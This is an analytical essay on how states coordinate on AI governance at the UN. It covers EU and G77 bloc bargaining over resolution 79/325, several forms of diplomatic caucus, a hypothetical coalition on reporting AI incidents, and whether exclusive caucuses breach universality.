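Under resolution 65/276, the EU's representatives may speak among the representatives of major groups, before the other observers. They may circulate documents, reply to other speakers, and present proposals and amendments that the EU's members have agreed on. They cannot vote, co-sponsor a resolution or nominate candidates, and the Assembly votes on an EU amendment only if a member state asks it to. An informal group needs no such resolution because any of its members can speak for the rest, as Japan does for the Group of Four.

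On a typical text, the work goes through six steps:

1. **Instructions.** The 27 capitals tell their missions in New York what to seek and what to refuse. In Brussels, national officials have already agreed on broad priorities for the Assembly's session.
2. **The coordination meeting.** The EU Delegation in New York convenes diplomats from the 27 missions, usually with a draft position in front of them, and takes the chair.
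3. **The agreed line.** In practice all 27 have to accept it. It covers the wording the EU wants, the wording it cannot accept and how far its negotiator may move.
4. **The single speaker.** One person delivers the statement on behalf of the EU and its member states. On AI the speaker has changed with the occasion. Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, spoke at the Dialogue's launch, as recorded in the European Union's *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue* (2025). Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, spoke in Geneva the following July, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).
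5. **Outreach.** The Delegation and the national missions divide up the delegations they need to win over. Spain may be better placed to approach a Latin American government, for instance, and France a West African one.
6. **The explanation of vote.** When the Assembly acts on the text, the EU puts on record how it understands the result. The EU itself has no vote, so a member state normally delivers the explanation. Denmark, which then held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council, did this for resolution 79/325.

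Coordination can also fail. In the Assembly's October 2023 vote on a humanitarian truce in Gaza, eight EU members voted in favour, four voted against and 15 abstained. Article 34 had little effect because the 27 members had no common position to uphold.

### What the blocs did to resolution 79/325

The UN ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, facilitated the negotiation. Costa Rica belongs to the G77 and Spain to the EU, although facilitators are supposed to act for all member states. The timeline in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists 12 consultations and readings with member states between 17 January and 11 June 2025, and five drafts by mid-July.

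In its opening statement of 19 February, the Group of 77 (2025) asked for a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a model its members knew. A plenary of government representatives would sit above the scientists, member states would elect the governing bureau, and independent experts would staff the working groups. The G77 also wanted the Dialogue to have two tracks, one for governments and one for everybody else, and to produce policy recommendations and shared governance frameworks. Its list of possible subjects for the Panel had five entries under opportunities and two under governance. The single entry under risks, "potential risks of emerging systems", was the only one that a member worried about frontier AI could build on.

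In the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the facilitators then summarised what they had heard. Two weeks later, on 14 March, the Group of 77 (2025) "strongly" rejected a selection committee for the Panel and opposed moving the Dialogue to a new location each year, which it said would make participation harder for developing countries. It also saw no need for a high-level review of either body.

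The EU had different priorities. According to the United Nations' summary of its explanation of vote, Denmark said that the bloc had consistently prioritised the Panel's scientific independence and the Dialogue's openness to non-governmental participants. A plenary of governments would have threatened the Panel's independence, and a separate governmental track would have threatened the Dialogue's openness.

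The facilitators tried to satisfy both sides in the first revision, of 15 May. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, it contained a "Plenary on AI" under the General Assembly. The plenary would meet twice a year, discuss the Panel's work and elect ten members of an independent committee that would appoint the experts. The G77 would have had a plenary, but with the kind of committee it had rejected. The facilitators dropped both from the second revision, issued less than three weeks later. They explained in their covering letter (United Nations, 2025) that they had worked from states' proposed edits and added "bridging proposals" of their own.

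The later drafts show where the remaining disagreements lay.

| | Second revision, 4 June | Third revision, 24 June | Fourth revision, 17 July | Final text, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States' nominations to the Panel | To receive due consideration | Same | Not mentioned | To receive due consideration |
| Limit on Panel members | None | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
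| Disclosure of conflicts of interest | Encouraged | Required | Required | Required |
| Capacity-building | "Capacity gaps" as a topic | Computing, skills and access, with a paragraph on help from UN agencies | Same | Same |
| Later text on AI governance | A chapter in the Global Digital Compact's review | A separate Assembly resolution | A negotiated declaration | Consultations on common understandings |

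Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) called the second revision a regression because states had regained control over appointments. It also reports that the G77 was not prepared to support the draft and wanted institutional arrangements to help developing countries write their own AI policies and laws. The UN General Assembly draft itself reduced the G77's first priority to two words, "capacity gaps".

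A week after that article, the facilitators issued a third revision of the UN General Assembly draft, which included much of what the G77 had been asking for. It specified access to AI applications, high-performance computing and related skills, added open-source software and open models to the Dialogue's topics, and provided for a later Assembly resolution on AI governance. It also made disclosure of conflicts of interest compulsory, in line with the EU's concern for independence. The timing suggests that the G77's refusal influenced the text but does not prove it, since the drafts do not show who proposed each change and other states may have wanted the same ones.

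On 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) circulated the fourth revision of the draft resolution as a "final draft" under a silence procedure, meaning that it would count as agreed unless a delegation objected before one o'clock the next afternoon. But a fifth revision followed in August, and the resolution that the Assembly adopted also differed from the July text.

CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) identifies July's main substantive change as replacing the planned resolution with a declaration. Another change mattered at least as much to the G77. The UN General Assembly draft of 17 July no longer asked the Secretary-General to consider states' nominations to the Panel, and it limited the number of experts from the same institution but not from the same country. In theory, one country with many universities and laboratories could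 have filled a large part of the Panel. The version that the General Assembly adopted in August restored states' nominations and the limit by nationality, but replaced the declaration with consultations.

The G77 got its language on capacity-building, a role for states in nominations, and an Assembly that appoints the experts. It gave up the plenary of governments, the separate governmental track and the fixed venue. It also had to accept a weaker outcome for the Dialogue and no new money for capacity-building, which existing UN agencies are only encouraged to support within their resources. The EU got a Panel whose members serve in a personal capacity and a Dialogue in which companies and civil society sit in the same plenary as ministers. In return, it accepted that governments would have more say over who joins the Panel than they would have had under an independent committee. Natorski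 (2025) argues in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that states remain the decisive actors in AI diplomacy even where others take part, and the Panel's appointment rules are consistent with that view.

The EU argued over who should assess the evidence and the G77 over who should benefit from the technology. Neither bloc made severe harm from frontier AI its main cause. A year later, the September signatories, who came from both blocs, asked for mandatory testing and an institution to verify it. None of these drafts from the second revision onward includes either proposal.

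### Whether coordination leaves time for persuasion

Critics have long complained that EU diplomats at the UN spend so much time reaching agreement among themselves that they have little left for other delegations. The EU holds more than a thousand coordination meetings a year in New York, or about four per working day. The meetings cover every subject on the UN's agenda, so each diplomat attends only a fraction of them, but in a small mission one diplomat may have to follow several committees.

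Research on UN groups partly supports the complaint about internal coordination. In *The European Union at the Human Rights Council* (2010), Karen E. Smith examined the Council's first years and found that the EU spoke with one voice but had little influence. The obstacles were internal coordination and the Council's membership. The African and Asia-Pacific groups together hold 26 of the 47 seats, so the EU would have been in the minority even if it had coordinated in half the time.

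*A Global Force for Human Rights?* (2008), a study by Richard Gowan and Franziska Brantner for the European Council on Foreign Relations, measured how far the rest of the General Assembly voted with the EU on human rights. In the late 1990s the EU had up to 72 percent support, but in the last two sessions covered it had 48 and 55 percent. Over the same period, support for China's positions rose from under 50 percent to 74 percent. EU members were still coordinating, so unity was not enough to keep other states' support. But the figures cannot isolate the effect of coordination meetings, because in those years the EU grew from 15 members to 27, China became a far more important partner for many developing countries, and the resolutions put to a vote changed from year to year.

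Diana Panke's *Regional Power Revisited* (2013) compares regional organisations in the General Assembly and treats their coherence and their success as separate things to explain. This distinction is useful because the value of coherence depends on how many votes it delivers. If all 193 members vote, a simple majority is 97. The EU's 27 votes leave it 70 short, so most of its work is winning support from other states after its own members have agreed. The G77 has a majority as soon as its members agree, so it can spend nearly all its time on internal bargaining. An hour of such bargaining sets the EU back much more, because it needs that time to seek outside votes.

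The 2025 negotiation is consistent with this. Delegations had 13 days between the zero draft and its first reading, but only five between the first revision and its first reading. A bloc with more than 130 capitals to consult can hardly produce detailed amendments in five days. In mid-March, two weeks after the elements paper, the G77 told the facilitators that it was still discussing its position on the secretariat. The G77 may have lost some influence over the details because it was slow, but its priorities still made it into the final text, probably because the facilitators wanted a consensus and could not have one without the largest bloc.

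Coordination also saves time. Once the EU agrees on a position, 27 missions can promote it, and a country with four diplomats in New York does not have to study every draft alone. The greater drawback may be rigidity. A negotiator presenting a compromise among 27 governments cannot give up a phrase without consulting them again, and by then the other side may have moved on. On 8 April 2026, in consultations on the first session of the Dialogue, the EU's representative said the bloc was still preparing its written contribution (European Union, *EU Statement*, 2026). On the same day, the Group of 77 (2026) pressed for travel support for delegates from developing countries, a request that 130 states can easily agree on and repeat.

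Most states cannot avoid these burdens by staying out of groups. Katie Verlin Laatikainen and Smith's collection *Group Politics in UN Multilateralism* (2020) observes that very few states act individually at the UN. Its case studies describe both standing groups and temporary ones formed around an issue, often with overlapping members. This overlap would mean more meetings for a frontier AI caucus. A German diplomat would have to settle a position with 26 EU partners, then with the caucus, before approaching the other members of the Assembly. If the caucus wanted something the EU had not agreed to, the duty under Article 34 would come first.

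G77 members are freer to depart from their group's position, since no treaty binds them to it. Kenya spent eight months of 2025 negotiating for the G77 and signed the September call a year later. The call is a leaders' statement, so signing it did not commit Kenya to vote against the group. A draft resolution on testing or verification might force Kenya to choose between the group's position and the call's.

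## Forms of caucus and how each works

Governments that want to act together on frontier AI without leaving their blocs can choose among the four forms of caucus below. The forms differ mainly in who may join and how far the drafting has gone before outsiders see the text. None obliges its members to vote together.

| Form | Who may join | Who drafts | Do members vote together? | How outsiders join |
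|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive caucus of democracies | States that the organisers consider democratic | The organisers | Hoped for, not required | They wait for an invitation |
| Issue coalition with a membership test | States with a good record on the issue | A member chosen by the chair | Not required, and members can stay out of a statement | They apply, and the members assess them |
| Group of friends | Usually any state that supports the cause | The co-chairs | Not required | They ask the co-chairs |
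| Cross-regional core group | A few states that the initiators choose | The core group together | Expected on their own text | They support or co-sponsor the text once it is open |

### A caucus of democracies

An exclusive caucus admits only states that meet a test, such as being a democracy, or only those its members invite. The UN Democracy Caucus, which did both, grew out of the Community of Democracies, which more than 100 governments launched in Warsaw in 2000. The Community had no permanent members. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Chile's Progress Report as Chair of the Community of Democracies Convening Group* (2004), the host of each ministerial meeting invited only countries accepted by a Convening Group of ten states, including Chile, India, Mali, South Africa and the United States. Before the 2005 meeting in Santiago, Chile's ambassador, Heraldo Muñoz, told a United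 Nations press briefing that a convening group of 24 had decided which countries would be full members and which would be observers.

The test caused resentment. According to UN Watch, an advocacy group that campaigned for the caucus, the organisers left Egypt, Pakistan and Malaysia out of the 2002 meeting in Seoul, and all three refused to send observers instead. At the UN Commission on Human Rights in 2004, the sponsors of a good-governance resolution had not meant it to be controversial, but Malaysia objected to its mention of the Community of Democracies, and Cuba then demanded a separate vote on the paragraph containing it.

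The caucus achieved little in return. UN Watch credits the Convening Group with helping to draft three resolutions in 2004, whereas the Chilean report says its ambassadors supported earlier resolutions, including the one on good governance. UN Watch was encouraged that states did not vote with the Asian Group, the Arab League or the Non-Aligned Movement on another of these resolutions, which concerned promoting democracy. But only eight countries abstained, so the vote was a weak test of whether democracies would break with their blocs on a difficult issue.

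RFE/RL (2005) reported that by January 2005 the caucus had more than 100 members, who were sharply divided over how to pursue human rights in the General Assembly. The previous autumn it had produced only a communiqué calling for consideration of non-binding resolutions on torture, the status of women and the role of regional groups in promoting democracy. It had no permanent structure or regular meetings.

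Later that year Mali coordinated a caucus statement supporting a new Human Rights Council, which Human Rights Watch (2006) and 32 other organisations welcomed. But when the Assembly created the Council in March 2006, by 170 votes to 4, the United States, the caucus's most prominent supporter, voted against it. Nothing in the caucus's rules stopped the United States from opposing a body the other members wanted.

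In 2008 diplomats in New York were already discussing how to revive the caucus, according to a leaked American cable (WikiLeaks, *cable 08USUNNEWYORK1005*). The Community of Democracies has no formal place in the General Assembly. El Salvador requested observer status for it in 2015, but the Assembly repeatedly put off a decision. In November 2025 the sponsors announced that they would not pursue the request at that session (United Nations, *Observer status for the Community of Democracies in the General Assembly*).

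Advocates of a democratic caucus on AI, such as Canada's Evan Solomon, could reply that the old caucus was too large and its subject too broad. A dozen democracies working only on testing frontier models might agree much more easily. That is plausible, but a smaller group would also start with fewer votes and leave out more democracies, which might resent it as Egypt and Malaysia did.

### A coalition with a membership test

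An issue coalition forms around one subject and may require applicants to show a good record on it. The Freedom Online Coalition, founded in The Hague in December 2011 to defend human rights on the internet, has 41 members. The terms of reference of the Freedom Online Coalition (2023) open membership to "all countries with good human rights records", and they spell out how members judge an applicant:

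1. The applicant writes to the chair, explaining why it wants to join and accepting the duties of membership.
2. A small support unit assesses its record. It looks at respect for human rights online within the country, drawing on independent reports such as those of Freedom House, and at how the government has acted in international forums. It also considers whether the government promotes internet freedom abroad and belongs to bodies such as the Community of Democracies.
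3. A steering committee, made up of no more than about a third of the members, decides by consensus whether to recommend the applicant.
4. The application goes to all members under a silence procedure, which usually lasts 15 days.

A single written objection ends the last step. The steering committee may then call a secret ballot, which requires at least half the members to take part and two-thirds of those voting to agree. The group has 41 members, so 14 votes could be enough to admit a country if only 21 members voted. According to a UK government policy paper, the Media Freedom Coalition, a similar group that works on press freedom, blocks an applicant only if at least a third of its members object.

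The Freedom Online Coalition's drafting rules would suit a group on frontier AI whether or not that group kept the human rights test. The chair asks one member to write a statement, normally within 30 days. The steering committee has a week to comment, the other members see the draft, and the text then goes through the same silence procedure. A single member's objection can block a statement in the coalition's name, but the lead drafter can then turn the text into an opt-in statement, which speaks only for the governments listed on it.

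Members of the Freedom Online Coalition can endorse a statement without the whole coalition joining. Its "undersigned members" issued the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025), which 24 countries endorsed, according to ICNL's *A Milestone for Human Rights in the Age of AI*. In January 2026, 26 members and one observer endorsed a statement on internet shutdowns in Iran, according to the coalition. A diplomat who hears that "the coalition" supports something therefore needs to check which members signed.

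According to CADE's *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance at UN dialogue*, the Freedom Online Coalition's statement for the July 2026 session of the Global Dialogue asked for human rights impact assessments, meaningful human oversight, remedies for people harmed by AI and independent scrutiny of AI systems. It also urged the Dialogue to connect existing UN processes instead of duplicating them. But the endorsers named in Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI, Urges Rights-Based Global* are current and former members of the coalition's Advisory Network, which has up to 30 participants from civil society, business, universities and technical organisations (*FOC-AN Terms of Reference*, Freedom Online Coalition, 2026). The statement is therefore good evidence of what the advisers wanted but weak evidence of what the coalition's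 41 governments were prepared to defend in Geneva.

Its effect on the session is just as hard to establish. The co-chairs included human rights in their summary, but several governments had raised the subject themselves.

A membership test does not keep a coalition together when a member's policy changes. The United States helped found the Freedom Online Coalition and chaired it in 2023. The coalition announced that the United States had notified Switzerland, the current chair, in February 2026 that it was leaving, following a White House memorandum in January. The coalition's human rights test would also be a poor fit for frontier AI. Kenya and Singapore both signed the September call, but only Kenya is a member. A test tied to the issue, such as having a national body that can evaluate AI models, would exclude fewer of the governments that want to act, but would favour richer ones.

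### Groups of friends

A group of friends is an informal set of states that support a cause at the UN. One or more governments start it, hold meetings, circulate joint statements and invite others to join. The name goes back to small groups of states that helped the Secretary-General with peace negotiations, such as Colombia, Mexico, Spain and Venezuela in the talks that ended El Salvador's civil war in 1992. Most are now larger and deal with a theme rather than a particular peace negotiation. A member can usually ignore a statement it dislikes without leaving the group.

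China and Zambia launched the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-building in New York in December 2024, with their two ambassadors as co-chairs. By China's account, representatives of more than 80 countries attended the first meeting. China had training to offer, having promised three months earlier to hold ten AI training programmes, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. Zambia's role gave an African government a say in the agenda and made it easier for other African states to take part.

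Joining requires little of a government, which explains both the group's size and its weakness as a caucus. Attending a meeting on training does not commit a government to support China on any resolution. China can still use joint statements to make its position look widely shared. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, did this with another group in December 2025, when he read out the first collective statement of the Group of Friends of Global Governance at an Assembly briefing on UN reform (Zhang (2025), in *Group of Friends calls for stronger, more inclusive UN*).

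There is little evidence that the group of friends on AI has changed a UN text. Resolution 79/325 gained detailed language on computing power, skills and access in 2025, which is what such a group would have wanted. But the G77 was demanding the same things through its own negotiator. The group may have helped its members prepare, or it may have made no difference.

States concerned about frontier AI safety could copy the format. A group of friends on AI testing, for example, could offer briefings from national safety institutes to any mission that asked. The group would help these states find supporters and teach diplomats the subject, but it would be a poor place to settle disputed wording, because participants who disliked the wording would have no reason to compromise and could easily stop attending.

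### Cross-regional core groups

A cross-regional core group is a small set of states from several regions that drafts a text together and then opens it to others. Because its members come from different regions, they deal with some of the objections the text would meet later while they are still drafting it. The clearest example is the Arms Trade Treaty. In 2006 Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Finland, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom proposed the General Assembly resolution that began work on the treaty. The resolution passed with 153 votes in favour and only the United States against. The seven remained co-authors, and when Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the finished treaty in 2013, its supporters took it to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3.

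The High Ambition Coalition in the 2015 climate negotiations began in a similar way but never drafted the treaty text. Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, spent months before the Paris conference privately bringing together ministers from rich and poor countries. They agreed on a few demands: a legally binding agreement, recognition of 1.5°C as a limit on warming, a long-term goal in line with the science, a common system for tracking countries' performance, and a review every five years.

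The coalition went public in the second week of the conference, when the EU and 79 African, Caribbean and Pacific countries presented themselves as allies. The United States joined, and Brazil followed just before the end. Countries joined by endorsing the demands, with no application or vote. The parties to the UN climate convention have never agreed on voting rules and adopt their decisions by consensus, so members had no votes to coordinate. They could, however, make a country that refused the demands look isolated.

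The Paris Agreement contains much of what the coalition asked for. Governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C, pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, and take stock of progress every five years. But small island states had campaigned for the 1.5°C limit since at least 2009, and a joint announcement by the United States and China in November 2014 had already removed one of the largest obstacles to an agreement. The coalition's claim to speak for more than 100 countries depended on counting all 107 members of two blocs, 28 in the EU and 79 in the other. The claim is therefore weak evidence of how many governments had taken part in the coalition's meetings.

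Several Indian and Chinese commentators saw the coalition as an attempt to split the developing countries. Cross-regional groups always run this risk because they succeed by persuading states to work with partners outside their blocs. Kenya, for example, could help lead a frontier AI text while remaining loyal to the G77, but other G77 members might suspect it of making concessions on their behalf. A core group can reduce this suspicion by telling the blocs early what it is doing, but it then loses some of the privacy that made agreement easier.

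### How the United States and China gathered co-sponsors

In 2024, the United States and China each openly sought co-sponsors for its own AI resolution in the UN General Assembly. Co-sponsors are states that put their names to a draft before the Assembly acts on it. They take on no duty to carry out the text, but a government thinking of objecting can see from a long list that few others would join it.

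| | Resolution 78/265 | Resolution 78/311 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsor | United States | China |
| Adopted | 21 March 2024 | 1 July 2024 |
| Main subject | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development | Cooperation on AI capacity-building |
| Co-sponsors | More than 120 | More than 140 |
| Method of adoption | Consensus | Consensus |

American diplomats started with the safety and trustworthiness of AI systems, on which their country had strong views, and tied this to development, which most of the Assembly cared about more. They negotiated for about three months and, by their own count, spent some 40 hours in group negotiations and took comments from about 120 countries. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, the ambassadors of the Bahamas, Japan, Morocco, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom appeared beside the American ambassador to support it. Their presence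 helped to present the resolution as more than an American project, though it does not prove that they wrote any of it.

The resolution had to suit everyone who had commented on it. Natorski observes that it combines the promise that AI would speed up development with a warning about improper or malicious design and use. It did not single out frontier models or create an institution, but it encouraged ways for users and outsiders to report vulnerabilities and AI incidents. Sponsors of a later text could cite that clause as agreed language, meaning wording that governments have already accepted and find awkward to reject.

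China had an easier task because capacity-building is the G77's own cause. A Chinese text on the subject could attract many sponsors before any rich country supported it. China still negotiated with the United States, which backed the text after securing references to human rights and to safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

The two lists of sponsors overlapped heavily. If 120 states sponsored one resolution and 140 the other, at least 67 of the Assembly's 193 members must have sponsored both, and China itself sponsored the American text. States could therefore co-sponsor without choosing between Washington and Beijing. A group working on frontier AI safety could aim for the same overlap, but these resolutions are not evidence that a demanding text would attract 120 sponsors, because neither called for anything governments would have found difficult.

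### The "Dialogue of Dialogues"

Diplomats have also proposed using the Global Dialogue itself to connect smaller groups. Before the Geneva session, its Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, told the ITU that AI governance discussions were scattered and that without the UN there was "no place where all this would come together". He imagined the Dialogue as a "Dialogue of the dialogues". Amandeep Gill, the UN envoy on technology, used nearly the same phrase, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. The organisers then named the closing plenary "Dialogue of the dialogues" in the official UN programme.

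Groups of states, regional bodies and groups that include companies would do their own work, bring the results to the Dialogue and look for ways to make them compatible. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that this would let small coalitions make progress without waiting for all 193 UN members. It suggests coalitions that pool computing power, and others in which governments, researchers and AI laboratories agree on standards for particular problems, such as detecting deepfakes. Common evaluation methods would let a developer prove once that its system is safe and use the result in several countries.

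Chatham House also reports that in Geneva Costa Rica proposed "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Countries would use shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documents, evaluation methods in several languages, and incident reports that others could read and compare. They would not have to adopt the same laws. Governments that disagree about a new UN institution could still take these modest technical steps together.

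The approach lets small coalitions present their work to other states but gives them no authority. A group could present a common reporting form in New York, and no other state would have to adopt it or respond. Chatham House accepts that the approach cannot place binding limits on the United States or China, and warns that it could lead to further fragmentation if governments handle it badly. Money would also affect which coalitions appeared. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) points out that the UN gave the Dialogue no new funds from its regular budget. Wealthy sponsors would therefore find it easier to prepare and present their work.

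Camelli and de Mooij want governments to go further than this and combine the scattered initiatives into one negotiated roadmap with annexes. The first annex would be a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and another would deal with access to computing power and skills. A small coalition could draft one annex while other groups drafted theirs, but governments would have to negotiate the roadmap in the 2027 consultations on common understandings or in the Assembly. If the annexes were linked, a state might accept model testing in return for access to computing power, or a dispute over money might hold up both. Norway, which later co-sponsored the September call, paid for Camelli and de Mooij's paper.

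### A hypothetical example: incident reporting in New York

Suppose a group of states wants the 2027 session to support shared reporting of serious AI incidents. The example is invented, and none of the governments named in it has agreed to such a plan. The group has until the session opens on 3 May 2027, and it wants one paragraph in the common understandings that the co-chairs will help governments reach.

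The group admits any UN member that names an office to receive incident reports and agrees to use a common form. A country with no AI developer can qualify, since an AI system built abroad can still damage its hospitals or banks. Applicants need not be democracies. The group borrows the Media Freedom Coalition's rule that an application fails only if a third of the members object, which keeps one member from blocking applicants for unrelated reasons. In a group of 12, a member would need three allies to keep a country out.

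Confidential reports need stricter treatment, because a description of how an AI system broke into a bank could help someone repeat the attack. Any member can therefore help write the text and use the form, but only members that accept rules on storage and disclosure receive sensitive details. A government worried about sharing secrets with Bahrain, for example, would not have to keep Bahrain out of the whole group.

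Kenya and Norway lead the core group, which also includes Costa Rica, Singapore and Estonia and so has one member from each UN regional group. Both leaders signed the September call. Kenya negotiated resolution 79/325 for the G77, so its diplomats know what the bloc will accept. Norway can pay for meetings and, because it is outside the EU, can circulate a draft without first getting the agreement of 27 governments. Costa Rica brings its own proposal on compatible incident reports and adds a Latin American state, since none signed the September call. Estonia can warn the others when a phrase would cause trouble in the EU.

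The five write a two-page first draft in December 2026. They define a serious incident as an event in which a general-purpose AI system causes, or nearly causes, deaths, major damage to essential services or unauthorised access to computer systems. The definition covers cases like those the September signatories cited. Each participating country sends a short report within 15 days of learning of an incident, describing what happened, the harm that followed and whether the danger is over. The country does not have to hand over a company's source code. The draft leaves out military systems, which fall outside the Dialogue's mandate, and proposes no inspections and no new institution.

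The drafters can build on existing wording. Resolution 78/265 encourages the reporting of AI incidents, and the Paris declaration promises shared reporting with a common classification. The OECD, a body of mostly wealthy economies, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in 2025, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Using these texts saves time, but the core group should not simply copy the OECD or EU text, because most Assembly members had no part in writing either.

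The first draft includes the offer on capacity-building, because a draft that treated it as an afterthought would probably meet the same resistance as the "capacity gaps" draft of June 2025. Norway and other donors promise to train staff in 30 countries over two years, translate the form into the UN's six official languages and pay for a shared technical team in each region for governments that cannot afford their own. The training is open to states that have not endorsed the text, so that it does not look like payment for a signature. A Kenyan official who finds that an AI agent has entered a bank's payment system could ask the regional team for help and learn whether another country had seen the same fault.

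In January the co-leads show the draft to the chairs of the G77 and the African Group, the EU Delegation and the Dialogue's two co-chairs. They also brief the United States and China, which have already agreed on a hotline for high-risk incidents and may want to know how the two arrangements would fit together. On 1 February, 13 weeks before the session, the core group opens the draft to every UN member. Any delegation can then propose changes, which the group discusses in public meetings before issuing a revised draft on 15 March. Delegations have six weeks for their first comments, compared with the five days they had for one revision of resolution 79/325. Opening the draft earlier would give the group's five members less time to agree among themselves, and opening it much later would give other states little chance to change the text before signing.

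The group may still split over where reports should go. Some supporters would probably want an international institution that could verify them, as the September signatories suggested, while others would insist on national authorities, as in Paris. The core group should settle its fallback before 1 February, while its members do not yet know whom a concession would embarrass. They agree that they can give up the institution but must keep the common form and the national contact offices.

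If the wider group has not agreed by 16 April, the co-leads stop negotiating and use an opt-in statement like the Freedom Online Coalition's, listing only the governments that accept it. Those governments start using the form among themselves and report on the trial to the Dialogue as one of its many smaller initiatives. They can bring the results to the review of the Global Digital Compact after September 2027. For the common understandings, they ask only for shared terms and comparable reports, which is close to Costa Rica's original proposal. Circulating two rival drafts would be worse, because it would give the co-chairs a good reason to leave out incident reporting.

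## Whether an exclusive caucus breaches universality

When a small group drafts a text in private, most UN members have no part in writing the first version, even if the group opens the text 13 weeks before a session. Whether this wrongs them depends on what the UN has promised. The UN presents the Global Dialogue as "a universal home for AI governance cooperation" where every country has a seat at the table. Universality, the norm behind this promise, is only partly law. It combines open membership, equal participation and general acceptance of the result.

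### What is law and what is custom

Open membership means any state may join. Article 4 of the UN Charter opens the organisation to "peace-loving" states that accept its obligations. But the Security Council has to recommend each applicant, so a permanent member can block one, as the United States did with Palestine in April 2024. The Global Dialogue is open to every UN member under General Assembly resolution 79/325. No rule of international law obliges governments to open every group they form, and the G7, the European Union and the African Union all restrict their membership.

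Equal participation rests legally on Article 2 of the Charter, which bases the UN on the "sovereign equality" of its members. Each member may speak, propose a text, move an amendment and cast one vote in the General Assembly. These formal rights have never implied equal influence, since the same Charter gives five states a veto in the Security Council. The Charter also does not give governments a right to be in the room while others write a draft. Sponsors and facilitators usually circulate drafts and hold consultations that any delegation can attend, but they do so out of diplomatic habit, not because customary international law requires it.

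General acceptance means that the states to which a rule applies broadly agree to it. The law requires this for treaties, because a treaty binds only states that consent to it. A majority can adopt an Assembly resolution, but sponsors usually prefer consensus, so general acceptance of resolutions is a matter of custom rather than law.

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) rely on consensus much more heavily. Van den Bossche's *In search of consensus on WTO consensus decision making* describes how 126 of them, including 90 developing countries, tried to add an investment agreement to the WTO's rules. They made up more than three-quarters of the membership, but one objecting member blocked them. If universality required acceptance by everyone, each state could veto rules that all the others wanted.

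### The argument against exclusive caucuses

An opponent of exclusive caucuses could argue in three steps:

1. Rules meant for all states need the participation of all states.
2. An exclusive caucus settles the text before the other states see it.
3. The other states therefore take part only in form.

If this is right, a caucus can breach universality even though every state keeps its seat and its vote.

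Few governments would dispute that rules for everyone need everyone's participation, but this doesn't mean everyone has to take part at every stage. A caucus's proposal has no force for outsiders unless the forum adopts it, though members can apply it among themselves without anyone else's permission. Annalena Baerbock, then President of the UN General Assembly, made a similar point in Geneva on 6 July 2026. According to Donmez (2026), she told governments that they did not have to wait for a governance structure on which all 193 members agreed, and that countries acting together could shape AI governance before then, as cross-regional coalitions had done on climate change and human rights.

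Baerbock's remark provides only limited support for an exclusive caucus. She was talking about protecting children from AI, not controlling frontier models, and the coalitions she praised were cross-regional. She was also urging governments to adopt their own safeguards, which leaves other states free to do as they like. A group that wants the Assembly to recommend its safeguards to all states needs further justification.

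Most caucuses lack the votes to settle a text beforehand. The 20 states behind the September call would be 77 votes short of a majority if every UN member voted. The G77 could settle an ordinary vote in advance, yet few diplomats regard its meetings as a breach of universality. Blocs routinely agree on positions before UN negotiations, and one of them, the EU, requires countries to respect democracy and the rule of law in order to join. If prior agreement within a restricted group were a breach in itself, the EU and the G77 would be in breach too.

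Access to drafting is a matter of custom, and what states have long accepted from one another is good evidence of what that custom allows, though a common practice can still be unfair.

A better reply for the opponent is that a caucus on frontier AI might include most of the governments with institutes that can test advanced models. A mission with four diplomats and no AI specialist would struggle to judge a finished technical draft, let alone propose an alternative. Twenty governments could then settle a good deal without a majority.

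Once the group's text is public, the group's behaviour determines whether outsiders take part in more than name. Other states need to see the draft in time to consult their capitals. The sponsors should explain why they reject a proposal and be willing to accept some. A group that met in private can still do all this. An open process does not guarantee meaningful participation. Every UN member could join the negotiation of resolution 79/325, but the deadlines were so short that some of the smaller missions may have taken part in little more than name.

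### Three test cases

Suppose 12 governments write a text on incident reporting in private, publish it three months before the session and revise it when others object. The other governments lose the chance to write the first draft, which largely determines what delegates argue about. But they keep all their legal rights and have a fair opportunity to bargain, so the group does not breach universality in any of its meanings.

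Suppose the 12 gather enough allies to win a vote and announce that they will accept no amendments. They have still not broken the law. Any delegation may propose an amendment, and the Assembly votes on amendments before it votes on the text, unless a majority first passes a no-action motion, which ends debate without deciding on the proposal's substance. But the group has broken the custom that sponsors negotiate. The other states can speak and vote, but nothing they say will alter the text, which is what the opponent means by taking part only in form. The breach would be the same if the group had admitted every state that asked to join.

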